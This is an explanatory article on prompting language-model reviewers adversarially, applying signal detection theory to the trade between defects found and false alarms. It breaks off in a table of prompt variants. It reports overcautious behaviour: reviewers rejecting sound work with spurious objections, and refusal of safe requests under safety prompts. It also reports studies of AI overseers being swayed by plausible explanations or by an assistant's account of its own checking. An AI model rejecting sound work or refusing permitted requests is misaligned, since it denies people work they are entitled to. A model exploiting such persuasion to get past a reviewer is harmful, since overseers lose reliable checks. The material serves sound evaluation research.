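# Adversarial framing of language-model reviewers and the trade between defects found and false alarms

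## What a reviewer is asked to do and how its errors are counted

A language-model reviewer is a large language model that checks a piece of work, such as a code change, a mathematical proof, a plan or a research manuscript, and reports whether anything is wrong with it. Its output may be a verdict on the whole item, a list of specific objections, or both. Each objection is called a finding, and a finding is spurious if it objects to something that is not a defect. A neutral framing asks the reviewer whether the work is correct, without favouring either answer. An adversarial framing casts the reviewer as an opponent of the work, such as a harsh critic, an attacker or a skeptic, whose job is to find fault. Some tools offer both framings. According to *codex-plugin-cc* (2026), the plugin that OpenAI released in March 2026 for the coding tool Claude Code has an ordinary review engine and a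 separate "adversarial analysis".

Teams use the adversarial version because models tend to approve too much. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the checkers approved more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Too many objections also cause trouble. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The two cases are hardly comparable, since curl's reports came from outsiders hoping for a reward, but they illustrate the two errors that teams have to balance when they use an adversarial instruction, missed defects and false alarms.

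### One change under two instructions

Suppose a developer shortens one line of a Python function. The comment above the function states what it must do.

```diff
 # Return the last n entries of the list log, where n is 0 or more.
 # If log holds fewer than n entries, return all of them.
 def last_entries(log, n):
-    return log[max(len(log) - n, 0):]
+    return log[-n:]
```

The new line has one defect. A request for the last 0 entries returns the whole list instead of an empty one, because minus zero is zero. For every other permitted n, the two lines give the same result. The outputs below are invented but typical.

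| | Neutral framing | Adversarial framing |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Does the code meet the requirement? | You are a hostile reviewer. This code is broken. Find out how. |
| Verdict | Yes | No |
| Findings | None | 1. With n = 0 the function returns the whole list. 2. If n exceeds the length of the list, the slice raises an index error. 3. The function crashes if log is None. |

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) put the neutral question to five models. Finding 1 is real. Finding 2 is false, because a Python slice stops at the end of the list. Finding 3 is true of the code, but the requirement guarantees a list, so the crash is not a defect. Jin and Chen classify the reasons models give for rejecting correct code, and they call objections like the last two "imagined runtime", meaning speculation about index errors or missing values that neither the code nor the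 requirement supports.

Here the adversarial reviewer caught a defect that the neutral one missed, but it also reported two spurious findings. If the change is reversed, so that the developer replaces the short line with the long one, the result is a clean item, meaning a piece of work known to contain no defect of the kind being looked for. A reviewer could write findings 2 and 3 about it just as easily, and would then be rejecting sound work.

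### Verdicts and lists of findings

A reviewer that gives a verdict on each item can be wrong at most once per clean item, so its false-alarm rate is the number of clean items it flags divided by the total number of clean items. A list of findings has no such denominator, because nobody can count the objections that a reviewer might have raised about `last_entries` and rightly did not. For a list, one can instead compute precision, which is the share of findings that are right (one in three above), and the number of spurious findings per item (two above).

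Radiology has the same problem when readers mark suspected lesions anywhere on a scan. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* explains that *receiver operating characteristic* analysis, the standard way to plot hits against false alarms, applies only to yes-or-no decisions about a whole case. For individual marks, researchers plot the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per case. The share cannot exceed 1.0, but the number of false marks has no upper limit, as *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of low-dose CT scans, states. An adversarial instruction that lengthens a reviewer's list can therefore keep adding false findings after the reviewer has found every defect.

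A list of findings can be converted back into a verdict. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy*, a brain-imaging study, counted the share of control subjects with any false finding, alongside the mean number of false findings per control. A software team can do the same by running its reviewer on clean changes and treating any claimed defect as a rejection. This requires clean changes, which the larger code-review benchmarks mostly lack.

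Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built 1,800 review tasks from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They measure the share of tasks in which the known bug appears among the reviewer's top *k* findings. On the open-source tasks, the best system reached 71.9% with *k* set at five. The limit of *k* findings matters when comparing framings, because without it a reviewer could raise its score by reporting more. But every task contains a bug, so the benchmark does not measure a false-alarm rate.

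Such benchmarks can also understate precision, because a finding that matches no recorded defect may still be right. Yang and colleagues object that benchmarks using human review comments as the answer key penalise valid findings that the original reviewers missed. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports that some configurations of Claude Code found 23–29% of the known issues with a precision of 7–8%, or roughly a dozen unmatched comments for every matched one. Some of the unmatched comments were presumably valid, so the reported precision is a lower bound.

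*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) deals with the difficulty by reporting both the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) in which the reviewer finds the single labelled defect and the share of comments that a judging model rates as useful. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, scored 8.1% on the first measure and 78.0% on the second. Useful comments include suggestions about style and speed, so the second measure is not precision in finding defects, and a team that looked only at it would badly overrate the tool.

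### The table of outcomes

Including clean items lets researchers count all four outcomes of a verdict. For *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 pairs of backtests, simulations of a trading strategy on past market data. Each pair consists of a sound backtest and an otherwise identical one with a planted error of method, such as using a future price to choose today's trade.

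The pairing helps expose false alarms. In one example, the reviewer correctly flagged the planted use of future prices, then wrongly flagged the sound twin for leaking data, citing as evidence the lines that prevent the leak. Ulesov and colleagues observe that without the twin, this second finding would have looked like a plausible insight.

In one experiment they held the model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and the rest of the prompt fixed and changed only the role assigned to the reviewer. In the role of "risk manager", which they class as having an adversarial connotation, the model produced these counts on the code versions:

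| | Defective items | Clean items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 46 (hits) | 6 (false alarms) | 52 |
| Passed | 2 (misses) | 42 (correct passes) | 44 |
| Total | 48 | 48 | 96 |

Four quantities follow from the table.

- Recall, also called the hit rate, is the share of defective items that the reviewer flags: 46/48, or 95.8%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags: 6/48, or 12.5%.
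- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 46/52, or 88.5%.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are defective: 48/96, or 50%.

In the plainer role of "auditor", the same model flagged all 48 defective items and none of the clean ones, so the adversarial role did worse on both counts here. The difference is small (two misses and six false alarms) and comes from a single run of one model, with a prompt that also warned that clean items were common. In other comparisons, recall and false alarms rise together. In those cases, the rates alone don't show whether the reviewer has gained sensitivity (how well it tells defective from clean work) or only lowered its criterion (how much evidence it requires before it objects).

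Recall and the false-alarm rate each concern one column of the table, so a change in the mix of items leaves them alone as long as the items themselves stay similar. Precision mixes the columns and depends heavily on the base rate. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If the risk manager reviewed 1,000 backtests, 50 of them defective, it would flag about 48 of the defective ones and about 119 of the 950 clean ones. Its precision would fall from 88.5% to 29%, though the reviewer had not changed. Benchmarks with equal numbers of defective and clean items therefore overstate the precision a team will see if most of its work is sound.

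Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is also misleading. About 7.5% of the human-labelled feedback in the study by Jain and colleagues was invalid. At that base rate, a reviewer with 25% recall and a 4% false-alarm rate misses three in four defects but is still right about 91% of the time. A reviewer that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

These counts assume that the items labelled clean contain no defects. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reread proofs that human graders had marked correct but their model reviewers had rejected. Of 20 such apparent false alarms by GPT-5, nine pointed to critical errors that the graders had missed, nine concerned minor slips, and two were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. A measured false-alarm rate can therefore overstate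 how often a strong reviewer is wrong, while being roughly accurate for a weak one. A team that builds its own set of clean items would do well to reread the ones its reviewer rejects.

### Papers that label the table the other way round

Studies of reviewers differ in what they count as a "positive". Some treat the reviewer as a detector, like a medical test, so a positive is a defective item. Others treat it as a gatekeeper, so a positive is a sound item. A "false positive" can therefore mean either a sound item that the reviewer rejected or a defective item that it accepted.

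| Term | Name if "positive" means defective | Name if "positive" means sound |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | True positive rate | True negative rate |
| Share of defects missed (1 − recall) | False negative rate | False positive rate |
| False-alarm rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| Share of clean items passed (1 − false-alarm rate) | True negative rate | True positive rate |
| Found in | Ulesov and colleagues; Naik and colleagues | Jain and colleagues; Jin and Chen; Huang and colleagues |

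Jin and Chen report that GPT-4o, given the neutral yes-or-no question on a standard set of programming tasks, had a false negative rate of 26.2% and a false positive rate of 2.4%. A "positive" here is a program judged correct, so the model rejected about a quarter of the correct programs and caught 97.6% of the buggy ones. A reader used to medical tests, where a positive means a problem was found, could easily conclude that the model missed a quarter of the bugs.

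Even papers that use the same dataset can label it in opposite ways, as Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, and Huang and colleagues do with IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. Their summary scores are safer to read because swapping the labels changes neither score. Naik and colleagues average recall with the share of clean items passed and call the result balanced accuracy, while Huang and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the same two numbers.

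Other terms also change meaning between papers. In Jain and colleagues, "precision" is the share of a writing model's outputs that are valid, so it describes the work rather than the reviewer. In the brain-imaging study above, "false positive rate" means the average number of false findings per control subject and can exceed 1. The quickest way to check any paper is to find a sentence stating in plain words which mistake a rate describes.

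### Right verdict, wrong reason

If finding 1 were removed from the `last_entries` review, the adversarial reviewer would still reject a defective change, and the table of outcomes would still record a hit. But both remaining findings are spurious. A developer who acted on them would add a length check and a check for None, then ship the defect. A right-reason hit is a defective item that the reviewer flags for its actual defect, and only such hits are of much use to whoever must repair the work. The distinction matters for adversarial framing because a reviewer can achieve perfect recall by rejecting everything, without identifying any actual defect.

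One strict grading prompt tested by Naik and colleagues cut misses to nearly zero across most of their models. The models might have located the errors, or they might have declared most proofs wrong. To tell which, the researchers had GPT-5 Mini write down the error in each of 140 flawed proofs and credited a reviewer only if its objection matched. Their harshest prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", tells the reviewer to assume that a proof is incorrect until fully convinced otherwise. With this prompt, the open model GPT-OSS-120B identified the right error in 108 of the 140 proofs (77%). The researchers checked 15 of GPT-5 Mini's 140 error descriptions by hand.

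How closely a reviewer's explanation must match the recorded bug is a matter of judgement. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the explanation for each correct rejection with the recorded type of bug, using six broad types such as missing logic or a wrong value. The type matched in only 38–75% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, although the explanation described the symptom correctly in more than 90%.

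Those figures probably understate how often reviewers flagged faulty code for the right reason. In Jin and Chen's printed example, a digit-counting function loops until the number equals 12 instead of 0. The reviewer quoted the faulty condition and explained that it ends the loop too soon. This was scored as a mismatch because the reviewer described the defect as missing logic and the answer key lists it as a wrong value, but the explanation would have led any developer straight to the right line. The scoring also did not count an error in the same explanation, which claims that the loop stops early for 11223305 and 4123459 too. If the loop removes one digit at a time, neither number ever becomes 12, so the loop never stops.

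Ulesov and colleagues avoid some of this by scoring three things separately: the type of flaw, the lines cited as evidence and the proposed fix. In the auditor role, their reviewer cited the right lines for all 48 planted errors, but in six cases it proposed a fix for a different kind of flaw. Their scorer matches keywords and may have missed a few unusual but adequate fixes. The cited lines and the stated fault together seem a better test of a right-reason hit than the proposed fix, since a reviewer can find a defect without knowing how to fix it.

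## Telling better detection from greater suspicion

When a harsher instruction raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, signal detection theory can separate a gain in sensitivity from a lower criterion. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, for instance by asking listeners whether they had heard a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes later uses in lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection. The theory applies to any task in which a judge must tell two types of item apart, including a reviewer's decision to accept or reject a whole piece of work.

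### Evidence and threshold

In the theory, every item gives the judge some evidence, which for a reviewer is how faulty the item looks. Defective items look worse on average, but a subtle bug can look harmless, and sound code in an unusual style can look wrong. On a plot of the evidence, the clean items form one bell curve and the defective items form another further to the right, and the two overlap. The reviewer objects to every item whose evidence exceeds some threshold. Recall (H, for hit rate) is the share of defective items above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of clean items above it.

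Lowering the threshold raises both rates, because more of each curve then lies above it. Only a smaller overlap between the curves lets a reviewer find more defects and raise fewer false alarms at the same time. Two numbers describe the situation, sensitivity (d') for the distance between the curves and the criterion (c) for the position of the threshold:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

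Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Both formulas follow from the two curves. Let the clean curve peak at 0 and the defective curve at d', each with a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is at t, a share FA of the clean items lies above it, so t = −z(FA). The threshold is d' − t below the peak of the defective curve, so z(H) = d' − t. Combining the two equations gives the formula for d'. The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold, t − d'/2, which simplifies to the formula for c. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell defective from clean work. A positive c means that it is biased against objecting, and a negative c means that it is biased toward objecting.

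Instructions to human judges can change only the threshold they apply. Stanislaw and Todorov cite an analysis of jury decisions in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty from innocent defendants. An adversarial framing resembles such a definition because it is an instruction about how much doubt is enough. Which remedy will work also depends on whether the threshold or the ability to detect faults has changed. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has changed. A remedy aimed at the threshold would fail if they had instead become worse at seeing faults.

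### Three reviewers of the same 200 items

In a hypothetical set of 200 items, 40 are defective and 160 are clean. Under a neutral instruction, the reviewer flags 60% of the defective items and 10% of the clean ones. Its d' is 0.253 − (−1.282), or about 1.53, and its c is −½(0.253 − 1.282), or about 0.51. A new instruction raises recall to 85%. That increase could come from better detection (a higher d') or from greater suspicion (a lower c).

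| | Neutral reviewer | Harsher reviewer, same d' | Better reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (H) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate (FA) | 0.10 | about 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Hits, out of 40 | 24 | 34 | 34 |
| False alarms, out of 160 | 16 | about 49 | 16 |
| Precision | 60% | 41% | 68% |
| d' | 1.53 | 1.53 | 2.32 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.27 | 0.12 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.0% | 77.0% | 87.5% |

Both new reviewers find ten more defects. The harsher one has the same two curves as the neutral reviewer but a lower threshold, so it also raises about 33 more false alarms. (With d' fixed, z(FA) must equal z(0.85) − 1.535, or about −0.50, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 31%.) The better reviewer raises no extra false alarms. A team that tested only on defective items would see the same improvement in both cases. Every experiment on framing therefore has to determine whether the new instruction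 raised d' or only lowered c. Lowering c can still be worthwhile if a missed defect is far worse than a false alarm, but it doesn't make the reviewer better at telling defective items from sound ones.

Summary scores do not clearly separate better detection from greater suspicion. Balanced accuracy rises by two points for the harsher reviewer, although that reviewer is no better at telling defective from clean work. The score improves because the neutral reviewer was too reluctant to object, and the harsher reviewer's threshold is closer to the midpoint. Two models can also have nearly equal scores but make opposite kinds of errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models on a test of whether a model can tell when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have,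 while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

The criterion, c, is easy to misread on its own. In the last column of the table, c falls from 0.51 to 0.12 even though the false-alarm rate has not changed. The threshold has stayed in the same place relative to the clean items, but the defective curve has moved to the right, shifting the midpoint from which c is measured. A fall in c is clear evidence of greater suspicion only when d' has stayed about the same.

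### How prompts move the two numbers

The theory would be of little use here if every change of prompt changed both d' and c in a language model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this on a task unrelated to reviewing, in which models judged whether a human or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The study tested six open-weight models on each type of text, before and after post-training (the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant), with the two answer options in both orders, which makes 72 comparisons. Each comparison kept the texts the same and changed one sentence in the prompt, which gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. A higher stated share is a reason to answer "AI" more often but doesn't help a model recognise AI texts, so the theory predicts a change in c and none in d'.

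In many of the comparisons, the model gave the same answer to at least 98% of the texts, which left c no room to change. In the 14 comparisons without such saturation, c changed reliably in all 14 and d' in three. The average absolute change in d' was 0.10. The separation was less clear across all 72 comparisons, where the confidence interval for the change in d' excluded zero in 28, with no consistent direction. Laubrock could measure d' even in saturated conditions because it was calculated from the models' graded preference between the two answers. Researchers who find a small gain in d' in a framing experiment should therefore repeat the comparison with other wordings before attributing the gain to the role, since a sentence unrelated to the skill can also shift d' slightly.

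The adversarial prompt "This code is broken", from the `last_entries` example, is similar to Laubrock's sentence because it amounts to a stated base rate of 100%. Models may also overreact to such claims. When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal observer would multiply its odds of answering "AI" by 16. Five of the six post-trained models shifted their odds by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount on a logarithmic scale, although the size of the shift depended on how the sentence was worded. If reviewers behave the same way, a prompt claiming that there are many defects could lower the criterion by more than would be justified even if the claim were true.

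Research on refusals tests the effect of instructions more directly. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt, counting refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms. Average c was lowest, at 0.30, under prompts that stressed refusing and highest, at 0.55, under prompts that stressed answering. All 13 models differed in the same direction. After allowing for the other factors, the type of prompt accounted for 29% of the remaining variation in c and 8% of that in d'. More specific rules, including a default of refusing when unsure, lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

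An instruction to refuse resembles an instruction to reject, but refusing a request is a different task from reviewing work, and a harmful request may be much easier to recognise than a subtle bug. The three strongest models in the study were also given only 28 to 30 requests each, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models. For anyone choosing a reviewer, the more useful finding may be that d' depended far more on the model than on the prompt.

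Instructions can also reduce sensitivity. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) measured how well the probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right from wrong answers to factual questions. A system prompt that called for caution shifted the criterion by only 0.01 to 0.11 but reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompt also led them to refuse about a tenth of the questions. Even with these limits, the result is a reason not to assume that a change of tone leaves detection unaffected.

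### A change of criterion in reviewers of mathematics

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested three open-weight models on an actual reviewing task, checking step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. They left the request unchanged and varied what came before it. In one condition, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the same model had audited a different solution and then produced a corrected version. Compared with no prior exchange, the criterion c shifted towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and 13 of these shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in sensitivity, d', remained significant after the correction.

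For example, Ministral-3-14B's false-alarm rate fell from 69% to 63%, and its recall fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. These rates imply that d' barely changed, from about 1.37 to 1.40, while c rose from about −1.18 to −1.02. The shift still helped, because the model had been far too ready to object. One of the researchers read 50 of its original false alarms and judged 41 of them simply wrong. In one objection, the model granted that a calculation was correct and then complained that "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent". Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, and a team could easily have mistaken that rise for better detection.

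The absence of any reliable change in d' is weaker evidence than the count suggests. Mazaheri and Mazaheri measured recall and false alarms on separate sets of solutions, so the errors in the two rates are independent. Since d' is the difference between two z scores and c is half their sum, the standard error of a change in d' is exactly twice that of a change in c. A change in d' therefore has to be twice as large as a change in c for the same test to detect it. The estimated change in d' was positive in 13 of the 15 combinations, so a small gain in sensitivity remains possible.

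The same researchers also tested a sentence urging strictness, which is closer to an adversarial framing. It raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's false-alarm rate by 12.28 points. A plain restatement of the request raised the rate by 6.78 points, so the call for strictness may account for only about half of the increase. The researchers used this test to select models and did not report recall for it, so the reviewer may have found many more errors or only become more suspicious.

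### When reports of checking raise suspicion

An author's description of its own work can change how a reviewer judges it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) audited five models as overseers of another assistant. In each of 19 tasks, a user wanted a restaurant that met several criteria, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The overseer saw the candidate restaurants, a set of customer reviews and the assistant's recommendation, which either met every criterion or violated exactly one. If there was a violation, one of the reviews exposed it.

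Chen and colleagues varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its answer. The overseer saw no account, a four-step summary, or a detailed walk through every criterion. A fourth version added a claim that the assistant had re-examined one particular criterion. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the criterion it violated. The researchers also varied whether each customer review named the restaurant it described. They kept the overseer's instructions the same throughout. The overseer was always told that it was an independent quality-control reviewer, that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and that it should verify claims against the evidence.

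Across 4,551 judgments, overseers given more elaborate accounts raised more false alarms but still caught nearly all the bad recommendations. Recall was between 99.3% and 100% at every level of detail, and 98.1% of the hits were right-reason hits, meaning that they named the criterion the recommendation actually violated. The table gives the false-alarm rates for customer reviews without restaurant names.

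| Overseer | No account of checking | Most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% |
| minimax-m2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| gemma-3-27b | 37% | 58% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

Across all five overseers, false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Overall accuracy dropped from 80% to 70% because the overseers rejected more sound work, while catching as many errors as before.

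Some of this suspicion was reasonable. In about 60% of the wrong rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that a customer review didn't identify the restaurant it described. Adding the names eliminated that complaint and lowered the false-alarm rates, but the rates still rose with the level of detail, from 25% to 65% in qwen3-next-80b and from 5% to 30% in gemma-3-27b. About half of the remaining wrong rejections cited the lack of a customer review positively confirming some criterion. In these cases the overseer treated "not proven" as "wrong", as the "Extreme Skeptic" prompt for proofs explicitly requires.

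The audit shows that suspicion can rise steeply in some models while detection improves almost not at all. It also identifies the author's account of the code as something that a test of framings has to hold constant. If one reviewer sees a pull request with the author's long account of its testing and another sees only the code, a difference in their false alarms may have nothing to do with the role each was given.

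The audit is much less informative about d'. Without restaurant names, the overseers made about 285 judgments of flawed recommendations at each level of detail. They missed about four errors with no account and none with a detailed one. False alarms rose from 39% to 60%, so d' would have stayed constant if recall had risen from just 98.6% to 99.7%, a difference of about three misses. The reported values of 2.42 and 2.68 therefore cannot show whether sensitivity rose, fell or stayed the same. Harder errors, with evidence that is hard to find or incomplete, would leave room for recall to rise or fall.

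### Where the model stops working

Near-perfect scores cause a more general problem, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Researchers avoid this by adding half a flag to each count and one to each total, so that 285 hits out of 285 become 285.5/286. At the ceiling, the corrected d' depends on the number of judgments as well as on the reviewer. It is about 2.7 in the audit, but would have been about 3.3 with ten times as many judgments and the same perfect record.

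The backtest experiment by Ulesov and colleagues, which changed only the assigned role, runs into this limit. With the correction, the "auditor" has a d' of about 4.6 and a c of 0, and the "risk manager" has a d' of about 2.7 and a c of −0.26. It is believable that the adversarial role made the reviewer both more suspicious and less able to discriminate in that run. But the size of the difference means little, because 4.6 is the highest d' that 48 pairs can yield and the whole difference comes from eight verdicts.

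A second weakness is the assumption that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if this assumption is false, d' changes with the criterion even when the overlap between the curves stays the same. Researchers can't test the assumption with yes-or-no verdicts alone. They need graded answers, such as confidence ratings, to calculate H and FA at several thresholds and plot z(H) against z(FA). Equal widths give a line with a slope of 1. In Cacioli's three models, the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

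That study concerned factual questions, so its slopes may not hold for reviewers, but the 200-item example shows how much the slope could matter. Suppose it is 0.6, meaning that evidence varies more among defective items than among clean ones. A neutral reviewer that lowers its threshold until recall reaches 85% then has a false-alarm rate of about 51%, instead of 31%. Its calculated d' drops from 1.53 to about 1.01, although only the threshold has changed, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the harsh instruction had damaged detection. A reviewer that reached 85% recall with only 31% false alarms would have improved, but its d' would be unchanged, so the experimenter would miss the improvement.

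Confidence ratings help only if they vary with the evidence. In the overseer audit, qwen3-next-80b's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a sound recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Ratings this similar are of little use for building a curve. An alternative, which Laubrock used, is the probability the model assigns to each answer, where the provider makes it available.

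Besides suspicion, the criterion can reflect a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "no" favoured using it. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "no". The same preference would distort a comparison of framings. If the neutral prompt asks "Is this correct?" and the adversarial one asks "Is this broken?", "no" means rejection in the first case and approval in the second. A model biased towards "no" would then look suspicious under the neutral prompt and lenient under the adversarial one. Asking both reviewers for the same pair of verdicts, such as "accept" or "reject", avoids this particular problem.

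Lists of findings have no false-alarm rate, so a team can calculate d' and c only after converting each list into a verdict. The conversion works only if the reviewer is free to report no problems. An instruction to list at least three problems turns every verdict into a rejection. Recall and the false-alarm rate are then both 100%, and the verdicts don't distinguish defective work from clean work, even if the first finding on each defective item is the real defect.

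## Writing the instruction

The case for adversarial framing rests on three premises: reviewers approve work too readily, they do so because they are inclined to agree rather than because they cannot see the defects, and a hostile role removes that inclination. If all three hold, a hostile reviewer will report defects that a neutral one could have caught but let pass.

In signal detection terms, the argument is that the neutral reviewer has adequate sensitivity but too high a criterion, and that the role lowers the criterion. The argument includes no premise that the role improves sensitivity, so a team should expect more false alarms even if the argument is right.

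### Do reviewers approve too readily?

The October 2025 study by Jain and colleagues supports the first premise for one task. Each of its 14 models wrote line-by-line feedback on the 366 faulty programs, and the models then classified one another's feedback as valid or invalid. As judges, they received the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, counting it as invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code not in the program.

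The results imply a high criterion (c) but also a low sensitivity (d'). A judge that approved 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would have a c of about 1.2 and a d' of about 1.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback of any judge, 53.5%, and approved 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its c is only about 0.45, but its d' is also about 1.1, so it seems to have caught more because it objected more readily. A judge with this d' and no bias would catch about 70% of the invalid feedback and reject about 30% of the valid feedback. Because only 7.5% of the feedback is invalid, about five in six of its rejections would be wrong.

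Jain and colleagues corrected for the judges' leniency afterwards instead of trying to make the judges stricter. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. One of their two corrections was a "minority veto", which marked feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback.

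The second remedy, a regression, estimates what share of a model's feedback is valid. If *g* is that share, and a judge approves a share *v*⁺ of valid feedback and rejects a share *v*⁻ of invalid feedback, then the judge approves this share of everything it sees:

*P* = *g* *v*⁺ + (1 − *g*)(1 − *v*⁻)

With *g* at 92.5%, *v*⁺ at 96% and *v*⁻ at 25%, the judge approves 94.4% and so overstates the quality of the feedback by about two points. The researchers fitted all three quantities to the approval rates of every pair of models, with the human labels as an anchor. With labels for five models, the largest error in *g* was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the minority veto and 17.6 for the worst single judge. But the regression only corrects an average and doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are invalid, which a developer with one change to approve needs to know.

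Leniency also appears in other tasks. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was incorrect. But leniency is not universal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers, concludes that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting, yet it also describes one that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect mathematical answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones, and the code reviewers tested by Jin and Chen also rejected much correct work. A team should therefore first measure how often its neutral reviewer objects to clean items. If it objects too often, the argument for a hostile reviewer fails, because that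 argument assumes the neutral one is too lenient.

### Unwilling or unable?

The study by Jain and colleagues does not test the other two premises. It included no hostile instruction, and it does not show whether a judge that misses most invalid feedback fails to detect the problems or detects them without objecting. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. This suggests that some of it was too hard for them, although the result would be the same if all the models tended not to object.

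*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the second premise. Fourteen models judged answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. The study kept the image, question and answer the same and varied only whether an explanation supported the answer. A plain explanation lowered the average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right ones. The criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39, and average d' did not clearly change.

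Some of those judges could apparently detect the error. Of the wrong answers that a judge called "definitely incorrect" when it saw no explanation, it accepted 36–39% when it saw one. On a set of easy questions, the models answered correctly 93.2% of the time, yet accepted 16% of deliberately wrong answers without an explanation and 23% with a persuasive one. Willingness to agree is therefore part of the problem. An author's account can also have the opposite effect. The overseers of restaurant recommendations grew more suspicious as the account of checking became more elaborate.

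This willingness doesn't seem to be a general habit of saying yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". It also describes earlier work, consistent with its results, in which models leaned towards "no" when answering questions in English. A reviewer's leniency may therefore depend on the form of the question as well as on any attitude to the author.

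A third possibility is that the model has the relevant information but doesn't use it in its answer. In the study of human and AI texts, Laubrock also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. For short chat messages, these classifiers reached a median d' of 1.35, while the models' own answers were mostly near or below zero. Lowering the criterion can't fix this, because the model rates the human texts as at least as suspicious as the AI ones. Adding information sometimes helps. When 16 labelled examples were placed before each message, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 model conditions. If code reviewers fail in the same way, examples of real defects and of harmless oddities should help more than a hostile role.

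### A base prompt and five variants

An adversarial instruction usually changes several things at once. It may assign a role, presume that a defect exists, shift the burden of proof, state that one kind of error is worse than the other, and require a particular procedure or kind of evidence. Each of the first five lines of the base prompt below sets one of these components to a neutral value.

```text
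You are a code reviewer.
The change below may or may not contain a defect.
Give equal weight to evidence for and against a defect.
A missed defect and a false alarm are equally bad.
Give a reason for each defect you report.
```

The change has a defect if, for some input that the requirement permits,
the code does not do what the requirement states. If you find no defect,
report none. End with one word: ACCEPT or REJECT.

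[requirement]
[change]
```

Each variant replaces one line and leaves the rest alone.

| Component | Replacement line | What it should move |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You are a hostile critic of other people's code. | Criterion, by an unpredictable amount |
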